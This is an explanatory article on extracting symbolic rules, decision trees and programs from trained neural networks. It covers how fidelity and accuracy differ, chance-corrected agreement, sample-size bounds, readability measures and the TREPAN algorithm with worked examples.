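# Extracting symbolic rules from trained neural networks and testing their fidelity

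## What rule extraction is and what fidelity means

Rule extraction produces a symbolic description of what a trained neural network computes. The description can be a set of if-then rules, a decision tree, a finite automaton or a short program. Researchers have worked on the problem since the late 1980s, because neural networks often predict better than models that people can read, but their inner workings are hard to follow. A readable substitute would let a doctor or an engineer see how a system reaches its decisions, and let a computer check the system for faults. The extracted description is usually called a surrogate, because it stands in for the network. How well it does so is usually measured by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same answer.

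### A function made of weights

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function to get its value. In a feedforward network, the units form layers, and values flow in one direction from the input to the output. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to bring the outputs closer to the known answers on a set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and together with the arrangement of the units they determine the output for every input.

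Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A single output unit y receives five inputs, x1 to x5, each of which is 1 for true and 0 for false. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the constant is −9, and the output is true when the total exceeds zero. Suppose x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false. The total is then at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and neither x3 nor x4 can lower it, so the output is true whatever their values. The same arithmetic yields two more rules, and the three together describe the unit exactly:

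```
if x1 and x2 and x3 then y
if x1 and x2 and not x5 then y
if x1 and x3 and not x5 then y
```

A shorter version is that the output is true when x1 is true and at least two of the three conditions "x2", "x3" and "not x5" hold. The "at least two of the three" part is an m-of-n rule, which holds when at least m of n listed conditions hold.

Even here, the weights cannot be read as reasons. From the weight of 4 on x2, a reader can infer that x2 counts in favour of y, but not that it changes the outcome only when x1 is true and exactly one of the other two conditions holds. Craven and Shavlik list reasons why larger networks are harder to interpret. Such networks have hundreds or thousands of weights (billions in current language models). The effect of one input usually depends on the values of others, and may even change direction. Hidden units, which lie between input and output, rarely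 correspond to anything a specialist would recognise, because a meaningful feature tends to be a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.

Rules can exactly describe any network with discrete inputs and outputs, because the number of possible inputs is finite. But the description can be very long, and a short one can be hard to find. With n true-or-false inputs, there are 3ⁿ possible "if this and that" rules, since each input can appear in a rule, appear negated, or be absent. That is 243 rules for five inputs and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

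### Four forms of output

If-then rules are the oldest form. An invented rule set for a lending decision might be:

```
if income is above 40,000 and there are no missed payments then approve
otherwise refuse
```

A decision tree arranges the same kind of test in a fixed order, so that each case follows a single path from the first question to an answer:

```
missed payments?  yes: refuse   no: go to the next question
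income above 40,000?  yes: approve   no: refuse
```

For sequences, such as strings of symbols, a finite automaton is often a better fit. It is a machine with finitely many states that reads symbols one at a time and accepts or rejects the sequence. The automaton below starts in state A and accepts a string of 0s and 1s if it ends there, which happens when the number of 1s is even:

```
state A (accept): on 0 stay in A, on 1 go to B
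state B (reject): on 0 stay in B, on 1 go to A
```

A program can do things that no fixed number of states allows, such as comparing counts that grow with the length of the input:

```
count how often each symbol has appeared so far
output the symbol with the highest count
```

### Fidelity depends on the inputs

Write f for the network, g for the surrogate, and D for a probability distribution over inputs, that is, a statement of which inputs turn up and how often. Fidelity is then

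fidelity(g, f, D) = Pr[ g(x) = f(x) ], with x drawn from D.

In practice, people estimate fidelity by running both models on a sample of inputs and counting the matches. D is part of the definition, so a fidelity figure has no clear meaning unless D is stated. For example, the single rule "y if x1 and x2" is a simpler surrogate for the five-input unit than the exact description, but it is sometimes wrong. It disagrees with the unit when x1, x2 and x5 are true and x3 is false, and when x1 and x3 are true and x2 and x5 are false. Its fidelity depends on how often such inputs occur under D.

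| Distribution of inputs | Fidelity of "y if x1 and x2" |
|---|---|
| All 32 inputs equally likely | 87.5% |
| x1 true one time in ten, the rest even | 97.5% |
| x1 always true, the rest even | 75% |
| x1 and x3 always true, x2 and x5 always false | 0% |

The network and the surrogate are the same in every row. Someone who scored the rule only on data where x1 is rare would report 97.5 percent and would not know how the score changes when x1 is common. Inputs from the data where x1 is common are off-distribution, meaning they come from a different source than the inputs used to fit or score the surrogate.

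Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, showed that an overall fidelity score can hide large errors near the points being explained, using a trained network that sorted points in a plane into two classes. Burger picked 50 points where the network gave the two classes almost equal probability, scattered 3,000 random points around each, and fitted a simple surrogate (a logistic regression) to the network's outputs there. Burger then scored each surrogate on 4,500 new points around its target, using the squared difference between the two models' probabilities, so lower is better. The score averaged 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhoods but 0.1094 close to the targets. An overall score is a weighted average of regional scores, and with Burger's settings only about 4 percent of the random points land in the innermost region, so large errors there barely affect the overall score.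 All 50 targets lay on the boundary between the classes, where a simple surrogate is probably at its worst, so the gap may well be smaller elsewhere.

A surrogate can also have high fidelity while ignoring its inputs. If a network answers "no" on 95 percent of inputs, a surrogate that always answers "no" has a fidelity of 95 percent. Cohen's kappa can correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, which gives this surrogate a score of zero. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple rules that reproduce networks trained to make predictions from tables of data, requires the rules to reach a kappa of at least 0.8 and pass three other tests.

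### Accuracy and readability

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) defines fidelity as the probability that g(x) = f(x) and accuracy as the probability that g(x) = h(x), where h(x) is the correct answer. People easily confuse the two measures.

Fidelity limits how far a surrogate's accuracy can differ from the network's. When the two models agree on an input, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from inputs on which they disagree. A surrogate with 90 percent fidelity therefore has an accuracy within ten percentage points of the network's on the same inputs. Equal accuracy, however, is weak evidence that a surrogate describes the network, because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time may err on entirely different inputs and so agree on only 80 percent.

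A surrogate with high fidelity can still be wrong about the world because, as Burger points out, it may faithfully reproduce the network's mistakes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a less obvious problem in networks that predict a number instead of a class. Surrogates could closely match such a network's predictions and still miss the improvement in prediction that was the reason for using a network. In several cases they predicted worse than plain linear models fitted directly to the data.

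Readability is harder to measure than fidelity, and most researchers use size as a proxy. Craven and Shavlik introduced the tree-extraction algorithm TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, where they counted the questions in a tree and the symbols in those questions. Size is a poor proxy, since a short rule about an obscure quantity can be harder to follow than a long rule about familiar ones, but it is easy to compute and reveals a trade-off between readability and fidelity. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method that converts a network completely into a list of rules, so the full list has 100 percent fidelity by construction. Dropping some of the rules makes the list easier to read but lowers its fidelity. The first few rules accounted for most of the fidelity, so a short list can give readers the gist, but it omits the rules that describe rare cases.

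### The taxonomy of 1995

By the mid-1990s there were enough methods to need sorting, and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, supplied the scheme that most later reviews follow. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, set out its five dimensions:

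- the form of the extracted rules, and so what they are able to express;
- translucency, or how far the method looks inside the network;
- portability, or whether the method works on networks of any design and training;
- the quality of the rules;
- the computational cost of extracting them.

Rule extraction methods are often classified by translucency, the degree to which they use the network's internal structure. A decompositional method examines the weights and internal units, finds rules for each unit separately, and then joins them. Suppose a network has three hidden units, and the method finds that the output y is true when any of them is on. It also finds that the first is on when x1 and x2 are true, the second when x2, x3 and x4 are true, and the third when x5 is true. Substituting these rules gives a description in terms of the inputs alone: y is true if (x1 and x2) or (x2 and x3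 and x4) or x5. This example treats each hidden unit as either on or off. Real hidden units usually take a continuous range of values, and decompositional methods generally treat them as if they had only a few. Where that is a rough approximation, each unit's rules are slightly wrong, and the errors can add up when the method joins them.

A pedagogical method gives the network inputs, called queries, and records its outputs. It then learns rules from these pairs of inputs and outputs, much as it would from ordinary data. It needs no access to the weights and works on any kind of model. The five-input unit has only 32 possible queries, so the method can try them all. With 64 true-or-false inputs there are more than 10¹⁹, so the method has to choose a sample, and that choice affects which rules it learns.

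Eclectic methods mix the two, using information from the weights "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm", in the survey's words, as quoted in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018). The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Zhou classifies Validity Interval Analysis, which tests a candidate rule by passing ranges of values through the network, as pedagogical, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify it as eclectic. It produces rules that run straight from inputs to outputs, but it must read the weights to pass ranges through the network, so it is not pedagogical by the definition above.

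Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria for the quality of extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if those extracted after separate training runs classify the same test examples in the same way. Zhou objected in 2004 that the list mixes two purposes, getting a good, readable predictor and understanding a particular network, and that fidelity matters only for the second.

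### From 1988 to 2026

The first extraction method dates from 1988, when Stephen Gallant built expert systems that stored their knowledge in a neural network and needed a way to explain their conclusions. Much of the 1990s work followed Gallant in seeking if-then rules. In 1992, Lee Giles and colleagues began a parallel line of work, extracting finite automata from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. Rule extraction had its own workshop at the NIPS conference in 1996, but interest then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks did too. It returned with deep learning and the demand to explain it. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 89 papers describing 81 distinct methods, of which 78 describe a whole network and three explain single decisions. They left out recurrent networks and fuzzy rules, so the full literature is larger. Most of the methods suit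 networks with few layers.

The newest work is on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) rewrites small trained transformers as programs in RASP, a language designed to mirror the architecture, then removes every part that makes little difference to the output. It counts a program as faithful if, on at least 90 percent of inputs, the program makes the same prediction as the transformer at every scored position in the sequence. The method often recovered short programs from transformers that also worked on inputs longer than any in their training, but it failed on transformers that did not. The tasks, such as copying a string or finding its most frequent symbol, were much simpler than ordinary language.

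The threshold of 90 percent allows a surrogate to disagree with the network on one input in ten, and like every fidelity score it applies to a particular distribution of inputs. If a surrogate matches a network on all of 1,000 random test inputs, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that they disagree on less than about 0.3 percent of inputs from the same source, but we can't conclude anything about inputs from another source.

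The other open question is how far anyone can guarantee that a surrogate matches its network. For a unit with five true-or-false inputs, trying all 32 combinations shows whether the surrogate is exact. For larger networks, the counterpart is an equivalence check, which either proves that two models agree on every input in a region or returns a counterexample, an input on which they differ. Whether such checks are feasible matters because a proof that the surrogate never takes some dangerous action applies to the network only on inputs where the two agree.

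## Deciding what the rules are for and how to score them

People extract rules from a network for three main reasons. Some want to explain a network that will stay in use, often to look for faults in it, so the rules have to match the network. Others want to replace the network with a readable model, which has to give correct answers. Still others want to learn about the data, hoping that the network has picked up patterns nobody has noticed, and those patterns have to hold in new data.

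Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, scored one surrogate both as an explanation and as a replacement. Their network, DR-CAML, reads the summary of a hospital stay and predicts which of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes apply. Their surrogate was a set of linear models, one per code, trained on the network's outputs. It picked out the cases to which the network assigned a code with an average AUC of 0.98. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

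Whether the surrogate is a good replacement for the network depends on the measure. Against the true codes, its average AUC was 0.90, almost equal to the network's 0.91 and far above the 0.60 of linear models trained directly on the codes. But only 48 percent of its eight top-ranked codes per patient were correct, compared with 70 percent for the network and 55 percent for the directly trained models. As Wood-Doughty and colleagues point out, anyone who replaces the network can ignore how closely the surrogate agrees with it. They should probably also try training a readable model directly on the data, as Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

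Learning about the data is the hardest of the three. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models, two of them neural networks, on records from a large stroke trial. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, studied all 32 using only queries and wrote a surrogate for each. The surrogates fitted closely, with an average R² of 0.976. (R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average.) The language model also found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. However, of the problems it reported that could be checked, 60 percent failed the test Liu and Yang had fixed in advance, mostly because the effects were too small.

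Its discoveries did much worse. Of the 601 unexpected relationships it listed in the eight unaltered models, only 11 percent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent for random pairs of inputs. An ordinary statistical scan of the training data reached 28 percent, though its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also held in the training data, the two methods were about equal, at 33 and 30 percent. A faithful description of a model includes whatever noise the model has learned, so fidelity is little help in telling real patterns from false ones.

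### Where fidelity and accuracy conflict

Zhou argues for separate scores because fidelity and accuracy conflict on any input the network gets wrong. Rules that copy the error lose accuracy, and rules that give the correct answer lose fidelity. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma after comparing two configurations of an extraction algorithm. One produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, the other produced rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy, and the usual criteria gave no reason to prefer either.

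Zhou proposed dropping fidelity when the goal is a good predictor, and dropping accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. Zhou argued that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable for understanding it, because they cannot show how it works.

For tasks with two classes, simple arithmetic shows how far the conflict can go. Only disagreements between the surrogate g and the network f can make their accuracies differ, and with two possible answers, exactly one of the models is right in each disagreement. Therefore

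accuracy(g) = accuracy(f) − Pr[ g ≠ f and f is right ] + Pr[ g ≠ f and f is wrong ].

The two probabilities on the right add up to the rate of disagreement, which is 1 minus the fidelity. So anyone who knows both accuracies and the fidelity, all measured on the same inputs, can work out how often each model is right when they disagree. Suppose the network is right on 90 percent of inputs, the surrogate is right on 92 percent, and they agree on 94 percent. They disagree on 6 percent, and the surrogate's accuracy is two points higher, so the disagreements must consist of 4 percent of all inputs where only the surrogate is right and 2 percent where only the network is right.

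| Change to the surrogate | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 92% |
| Match the network where it was right | 96% | 94% |
| Match the network where it was wrong | 98% | 88% |
| Match the network everywhere | 100% | 90% |

Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on inputs the network gets wrong, since matching the network on any other input improves both. The conflict is therefore serious for a network that errs on 20 percent of inputs and almost negligible for one that errs on 1 percent. With more than two classes, the rules and the network can disagree and both be wrong, so fidelity and the two accuracy scores no longer determine how many disagreements are errors by the rules, the network, or both.

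Accuracy also counts all mistakes as equally serious, which is a poor assumption for a network that controls something step by step. Agreement rates can provably rank surrogates for such networks in the wrong order.

### A close fit that predicts badly

When a network predicts a number, exact agreement is rare, and researchers measure the fit by R² instead. Eshbaugh compared three models of medical insurance costs: a small neural network, a linear model trained on the data, and a linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions. The surrogate fitted the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the results were:

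| Model | R² against true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

Despite its score of 0.92, the surrogate lost all of the network's advantage and did worse than a model that never used the network. According to Eshbaugh, the network's advantage over a linear model lay in the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed.

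That explains why the surrogate scored below the network, but not why it scored so far below the other linear model. On the training data, no surrogate of the same form can beat a linear model fitted to the true costs by least squares. If the two models are fitted and scored on the same inputs, the surrogate's extra error equals the part of the network's error that is a linear function of those inputs. Here the extra error is 0.11 of the variance in costs, while the network's total error is 0.13. Training normally removes errors that simple, so some of the gap may come from how the data were split or the models fitted. Eshbaugh gives no margins of error for this experiment.

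In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models only on homes in the middle 80 percent of the income distribution, then tested them on homes both inside and outside that range. The table shows root-mean-square errors against the true prices, so lower is better.

| Homes tested | Surrogate's fit to network (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
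| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate fitted the network equally well in the middle and at the top, but it predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle and better at the top, where the network had become unreliable. The fidelity scores did not reflect this difference. The low score for the poorest homes is harder to interpret because R² depends on how much the network's predictions vary. If they vary less within that group, the same absolute error gives a lower score.

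### Allowing for chance agreement

The formula for Cohen's kappa, the correction for chance agreement, is

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of inputs on which the two models agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept its own proportions of "yes" and "no" but assigned them to inputs at random. If the network outputs "no" for 95 percent of inputs and the surrogate always outputs "no", p and c are both 0.95, so kappa is zero.

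A surrogate that, like the network, answers "yes" on 5 percent of inputs might also agree with it 95 percent of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is about 0.47. To reach a kappa of 0.8, it would need 98.1 percent agreement. If both models answered "yes" half the time, 90 percent would be enough.

Statisticians often treat this sensitivity as a defect, since two raters can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that the problem appears once one answer makes up more than about 60 percent of cases, and that an alternative called AC1 is steadier. However, AC1 is a bad choice for scoring surrogates because its formula gives a score of about 0.95 to the surrogate that always answers "no".

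Reporting fidelity separately for each of the network's answers is more informative. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this approach for data in which some classes are rare. The surrogate with a kappa of 0.47 matches 97 percent of the network's "no" answers but only half of its "yes" answers. If "yes" means that a patient needs urgent care, agreement on the "yes" answers matters more.

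Many networks output a probability, and converting it to a yes or no loses information, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". Burger proposes a skill score that equals 1 minus the surrogate's average squared error divided by that of a reference, such as a constant prediction. Both errors are measured against the network's output. A score of 1 means an exact match, and 0 means no improvement on the reference. Burger's surrogates averaged 0.74 overall but only 0.26 close to their targets.

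### How many samples are enough

Suppose a surrogate and a network agree on all N inputs in a random sample. If their true rate of disagreement were q, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for q gives a 95 percent upper bound on the rate:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts: 29 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 10 percent, 299 a rate below 1 percent, and 2,995 a rate below 0.1 percent. A claim of 99.9 percent fidelity therefore needs about 3,000 queries without a disagreement. With one disagreement it needs about 4,700, and with two about 6,300.

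These numbers are usually easy to obtain because the network's own outputs serve as the labels. Measuring accuracy is harder because it requires correct labels from another source.

The conditions on the sample are harder to meet. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and stresses that the trials must be roughly independent and represent the conditions of use. Inputs used to fit the surrogate do not count, nor do hundreds of near-copies of one input. A sample used to pick the best of several surrogates is also compromised, because the winner may have scored best on it by luck.

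The bound also applies to an average over all inputs. If the network outputs "yes" 5 percent of the time, a sample of 3,000 contains about 150 such cases, and perfect agreement on those shows only that the surrogate misses fewer than about 2 percent of the "yes" outputs.

A clean run, one with no failures, also does little to distinguish one low failure rate from another. By Kaur's formula, a clean run of 520 trials is 0.77 times as likely when the true rate is 1 in 1,000 as when it is 1 in 2,000, which is very weak evidence for the lower rate. It would take about 4,600 clean trials to bring that ratio down to a tenth. Kaur points out that each trial can give far more evidence if the test actively looks for failures, provided that it finds them much more often in a bad system than in a good one.

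### A four-part test

Even a large, well-chosen sample cannot show why two models agree. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* combines three scores with an experiment on the network's internals. It examines three transformers, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra. Each takes a table with some rows labelled and predicts the labels of the others without further training.

The researchers proposed a simple rule for each model. For TabPFNv2 and Mitra, the rule is a vote among the labelled rows, with each row's vote weighted by its attention weight at one late layer. The attention weight is the number by which the transformer multiplies information from that row. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the network's internal representations of the labelled rows in each class, then assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average. Both rules start from quantities inside the network, so they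 describe only the last steps of the computation.

A rule counts as faithful if it meets four conditions:

- its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's;
- its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's;
- its answers agree with the network's at a kappa of at least 0.8;
- it still matches the network after an intervention that preserves only the parts named in the rule.

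The kappa condition catches rules that reach the right accuracy by being correct on different examples. The intervention is there to catch rules that track the network without describing the parts it relies on. On 49 classification datasets, plus a smaller set of tasks that involve predicting a number, the study reports these verdicts:

| Network and task | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, two to eight classes | passes all four |
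| TabPFNv2, ten classes | fails on correlation (0.71 to 0.76 on the hardest datasets), borderline on accuracy and kappa |
| TabPFNv2, predicting a number | passes; kappa does not apply |
| TabICLv2, classification | passes all four |
| TabICLv2, predicting a number | fails on correlation and accuracy |
| Mitra, classification | 4.5 points less accurate than the network, passes the rest |

Some of the passes are weaker than they look. The study reports that 40 of 49 datasets pass for TabPFNv2 and 43 for TabICLv2, but its appendix shows that these counts are based only on the correlation and accuracy conditions. Averaged over all 49 datasets, the TabPFNv2 rule is 80.4 percent accurate and the network is 85.4 percent accurate, a gap larger than the three-point limit.

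The main intervention on TabPFNv2 also falls short of the fourth condition. The researchers gave every row equal attention at the layer named in the rule, and accuracy fell from 87 to 49 percent, about the score of always guessing the most common class. This shows that the network depends on that layer, but not that the vote is enough to explain the answers. The researchers accept that later parts of the network may contribute when there are many classes.

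Correlation also misses some errors because it ignores scale. The TabICLv2 rule passes a correlation test, yet its confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of 46 percentage points, compared with 4 for the network. The rule is good at predicting the network's output class but very bad at predicting the network's confidence.

### Measures of readability

Size is the usual proxy for readability. It can be the number of rules and conditions in a rule set, or the number of nodes (questions and final answers) or symbols in a tree. Liu and Yang's language model wrote surrogates with a median of 128 terms and an average R² of 0.976. A simpler surrogate with 42 terms, fitted by a standard statistical method, had an average R² of 0.959. Many readers would accept the slightly worse fit for a description a third as long.

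Experiments with readers suggest that these counts are only a rough guide, since a symbol count gives a repeated variable the same weight as a new concept. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) measured how quickly people could work with different kinds of rule sets, and found that extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them down much more than repeated variables did. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) covered six experiments in two subject areas. New concepts slowed readers in both areas, extra lines slowed them in only one, and repeated variables had no significant effect in either.

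*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews several studies in which people followed smaller models more easily, and one, by Allahyari and Lavesson, in which larger models seemed clearer. The results may differ because the studies measured different things, since people can find a short rule easy to apply and still doubt that it makes sense.

Size also depends on what the rules can express. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of two classes separated by the line y = x, a boundary that the single condition "y is greater than x" describes exactly. A decision tree that tests one variable at a time has to approximate the line with a staircase, which produces a long list of rules. A reader learns no more from that list than from the network's weights.

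Readers also differ in which form of rule they prefer. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), people saw four forms of rule for loan and fraud decisions. Whatever the form, 92 to 100 percent of their answers about the effect of a given feature were correct. However, AI researchers chose rules that add up points in 72 percent of assessments, while finance and risk professionals did so in 29 percent and more often preferred a rule the study calls directional.

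A more direct test is whether people can use the surrogate to predict the network's answers. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tried this with 340 participants and two small neural networks, one that graded wine and one that classified mushrooms. Participants saw a decision tree, a set of linear weights, or both. Weights helped most with the wine network and trees with the mushroom network, where the inputs affected the answer in less linear ways. Participants found trees, but not weights, harder to apply from memory than with the explanation in front of them. With either form, they were worse at finding a change that would alter the network's answer than at predicting the answer, so a surrogate that passes a prediction test may still be little use to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change.

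## Extracting a decision tree by querying the network

Standard algorithms for learning decision trees, such as C4.5 and CART, start with all the training examples, pick the question that best separates the classes, and repeat the process on each side of the split. Each split divides the examples further, so questions near the bottom of the tree are chosen using very few examples. With 300 examples and even splits, a node four levels down has about 19. Extracting a tree from a trained network can avoid this shortage, because the network can label any number of newly generated inputs. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in 1995, uses this approach. It is a pedagogical method, meaning that it uses the network only as an oracle to answer queries.

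### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN first replaces the label of every training example with the network's answer. It then starts with a single node and repeats four steps:

1. Pick the node where a new question could improve fidelity most.
2. Gather at least 1,000 inputs that reach this node, and record the network's answer to each.
3. Search for the question that best separates those answers.
4. Create a new node for each outcome, and decide whether it needs further questions.

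To pick a node n, TREPAN uses the score

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The score is therefore the share of all inputs that arrive at the node and on which the tree disagrees with the network, and the scores of all the end nodes add up to the tree's total disagreement. A node with a reach of 40 percent and a fidelity of 95 percent scores 0.02, while one with a reach of 10 percent and a fidelity of 70 percent scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands the second node first. Most tree algorithms instead finish one branch before starting the next. The order of expansion doesn't affect the final tree unless a size limit stops growth before every branch is finished.

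The inputs in step 2 are the training examples that reach the node, topped up with generated queries. Each query must satisfy the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to the node. TREPAN draws a random value for each feature within those limits, following the frequencies in the training data.

TREPAN's questions are m-of-n rules, which it finds by hill climbing. It starts with the best question about a single feature and adds one condition at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. At each step it keeps the best change, and it stops when no change helps. It scores questions by gain ratio, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the network's answer divided by the uncertainty about which way an input will go at the split.

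The five-input unit from the first section shows how the search works. Its output is true when x1 is true and at least two of "x2", "x3" and "not x5" hold. If all 32 inputs are equally likely, the search for the first question goes through these steps, with the gain ratio on the right:

```
x1                                    0.31
at least 2 of {x1, x2}                0.37
at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3}            0.54
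at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not x5}    0.65
```

Adding another condition does not raise the ratio. The output is always false when fewer than three of the four conditions hold. Otherwise it depends only on x1, so adding a second test, on x1, describes the output exactly. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs six tests.

TREPAN makes a node a leaf when there is 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the inputs reaching it get the same answer from the network. A leaf can therefore still disagree with the network on about one in twenty of its inputs. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives a formula by which 52 unanimous answers are enough at these settings. TREPAN also stops growing the tree when it has 15 questions, the number in a full tree with four levels of questions.

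### Results on four datasets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class tasks: diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients, recognising promoters (DNA sequences where the reading of a gene begins) among 468 examples, recognising protein-coding regions in 20,000 stretches of DNA, and predicting the party of 435 members of the US House of Representatives from their votes. They compared TREPAN's trees with those that C4.5 learned from the original labels. All scores come from examples that neither the networks nor the tree algorithms had used.

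| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The trees retained 80 percent of the network's accuracy advantage over C4.5 on heart disease, about half on promoters and voting, and 29 percent on protein coding.

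For protein coding, TREPAN's trees had 10 questions and C4.5's had 155, but this difference overstates the gain in readability. TREPAN was limited to 15 questions while C4.5 had no limit, and TREPAN's questions are longer. TREPAN's trees had 36 conditions, compared with 155 for C4.5. For promoters, TREPAN's trees had about 24 conditions and C4.5's about 11. Craven and Shavlik also tested ID2-of-3, which learns trees with m-of-n questions from the original labels. On protein coding, it needed 66 questions with 455 conditions and was slightly less accurate than TREPAN, so m-of-n questions alone do not explain TREPAN's results.

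The accuracy identity from the previous section shows what the disagreements consist of. On voting, the tree and the network disagree on 4.1 percent of cases, and the tree's accuracy is 1.4 points lower. The tree must therefore be wrong on 2.75 percent of cases that the network gets right, and right on 1.35 percent that the network gets wrong. That is about 12 and 6 of the 435 representatives. The same calculation works for the other datasets:

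| Dataset | Only the network is right | Only the tree is right | Share of the network's errors that the tree reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4.3% | 1.6% | 90% |
| Promoters | 8.65% | 5.65% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 5.15% | 2.45% | 58% |
| Voting | 2.75% | 1.35% | 83% |

On promoters, the tree has an overall fidelity of 85.7 percent, but it gives the correct answer in 60 percent of the cases where the network is wrong. Anyone reading the tree to find out where the network fails would therefore miss most of its failures.

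### Queries that never occur

TREPAN's main weakness is that it draws each feature of a query from that feature's own distribution and ignores correlations between features. Suppose 20 percent of the people in a dataset are children, 60 percent hold a driving licence, and no child does. If TREPAN draws the two features separately, 12 percent of its queries will describe children with driving licences. The training data contained no such cases, so the network's answers to them are more or less arbitrary. TREPAN still counts these cases when it calculates reach and fidelity, and it may use up some of its 15 questions on them.

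In the thesis version of TREPAN, Craven partly corrected this by estimating the distributions again at lower nodes, using only the training examples that reach them. In the example, once the tree has split on age, the estimated share of licence holders on the children's side falls to zero. TREPAN uses the new estimate only if a statistical test shows that it differs from the one higher up, because an estimate from few examples may be worse than none. The correction made almost no difference on any of six tasks, which were the original four plus predicting the stress in English words and diagnosing faults in telephone lines.

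Craven also ran TREPAN on the six tasks without generated queries, using only the training examples with the network's labels. Fidelity fell on heart disease, word stress and promoters. It hardly changed on voting or protein coding, where the training set was already large. On the telephone task, fidelity was considerably higher without the queries. Craven attributes this to misleading queries, because many features in the telephone data depend on one another.

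Using real, unlabeled inputs avoids the problem. Craven gives the example of molecular biology, which has many unclassified DNA sequences.

### Sampling from a fitted distribution

When there are too few real inputs, a better model of the data can help. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) fits a mixture of normal distributions to the training inputs. Each component describes a cluster of similar inputs, so in the licence example one could cover children and another adults. The mixture does not capture dependence between features inside a cluster, because the features are independent within each component.

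Their algorithm tests one feature at each split, for example whether age is at most 50, so the inputs that reach a node fill a box with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. To draw an input from the box, the algorithm calculates how much of each component lies inside it, picks a component with probability proportional to that amount, and draws each feature from the component's normal distribution, cut off at the edges of the box. Every draw is usable, whereas Breiman and Shang's earlier "born-again trees" method drew from the whole distribution and threw away inputs that did not reach the node. After ten even splits, that method keeps only about one draw in a thousand.

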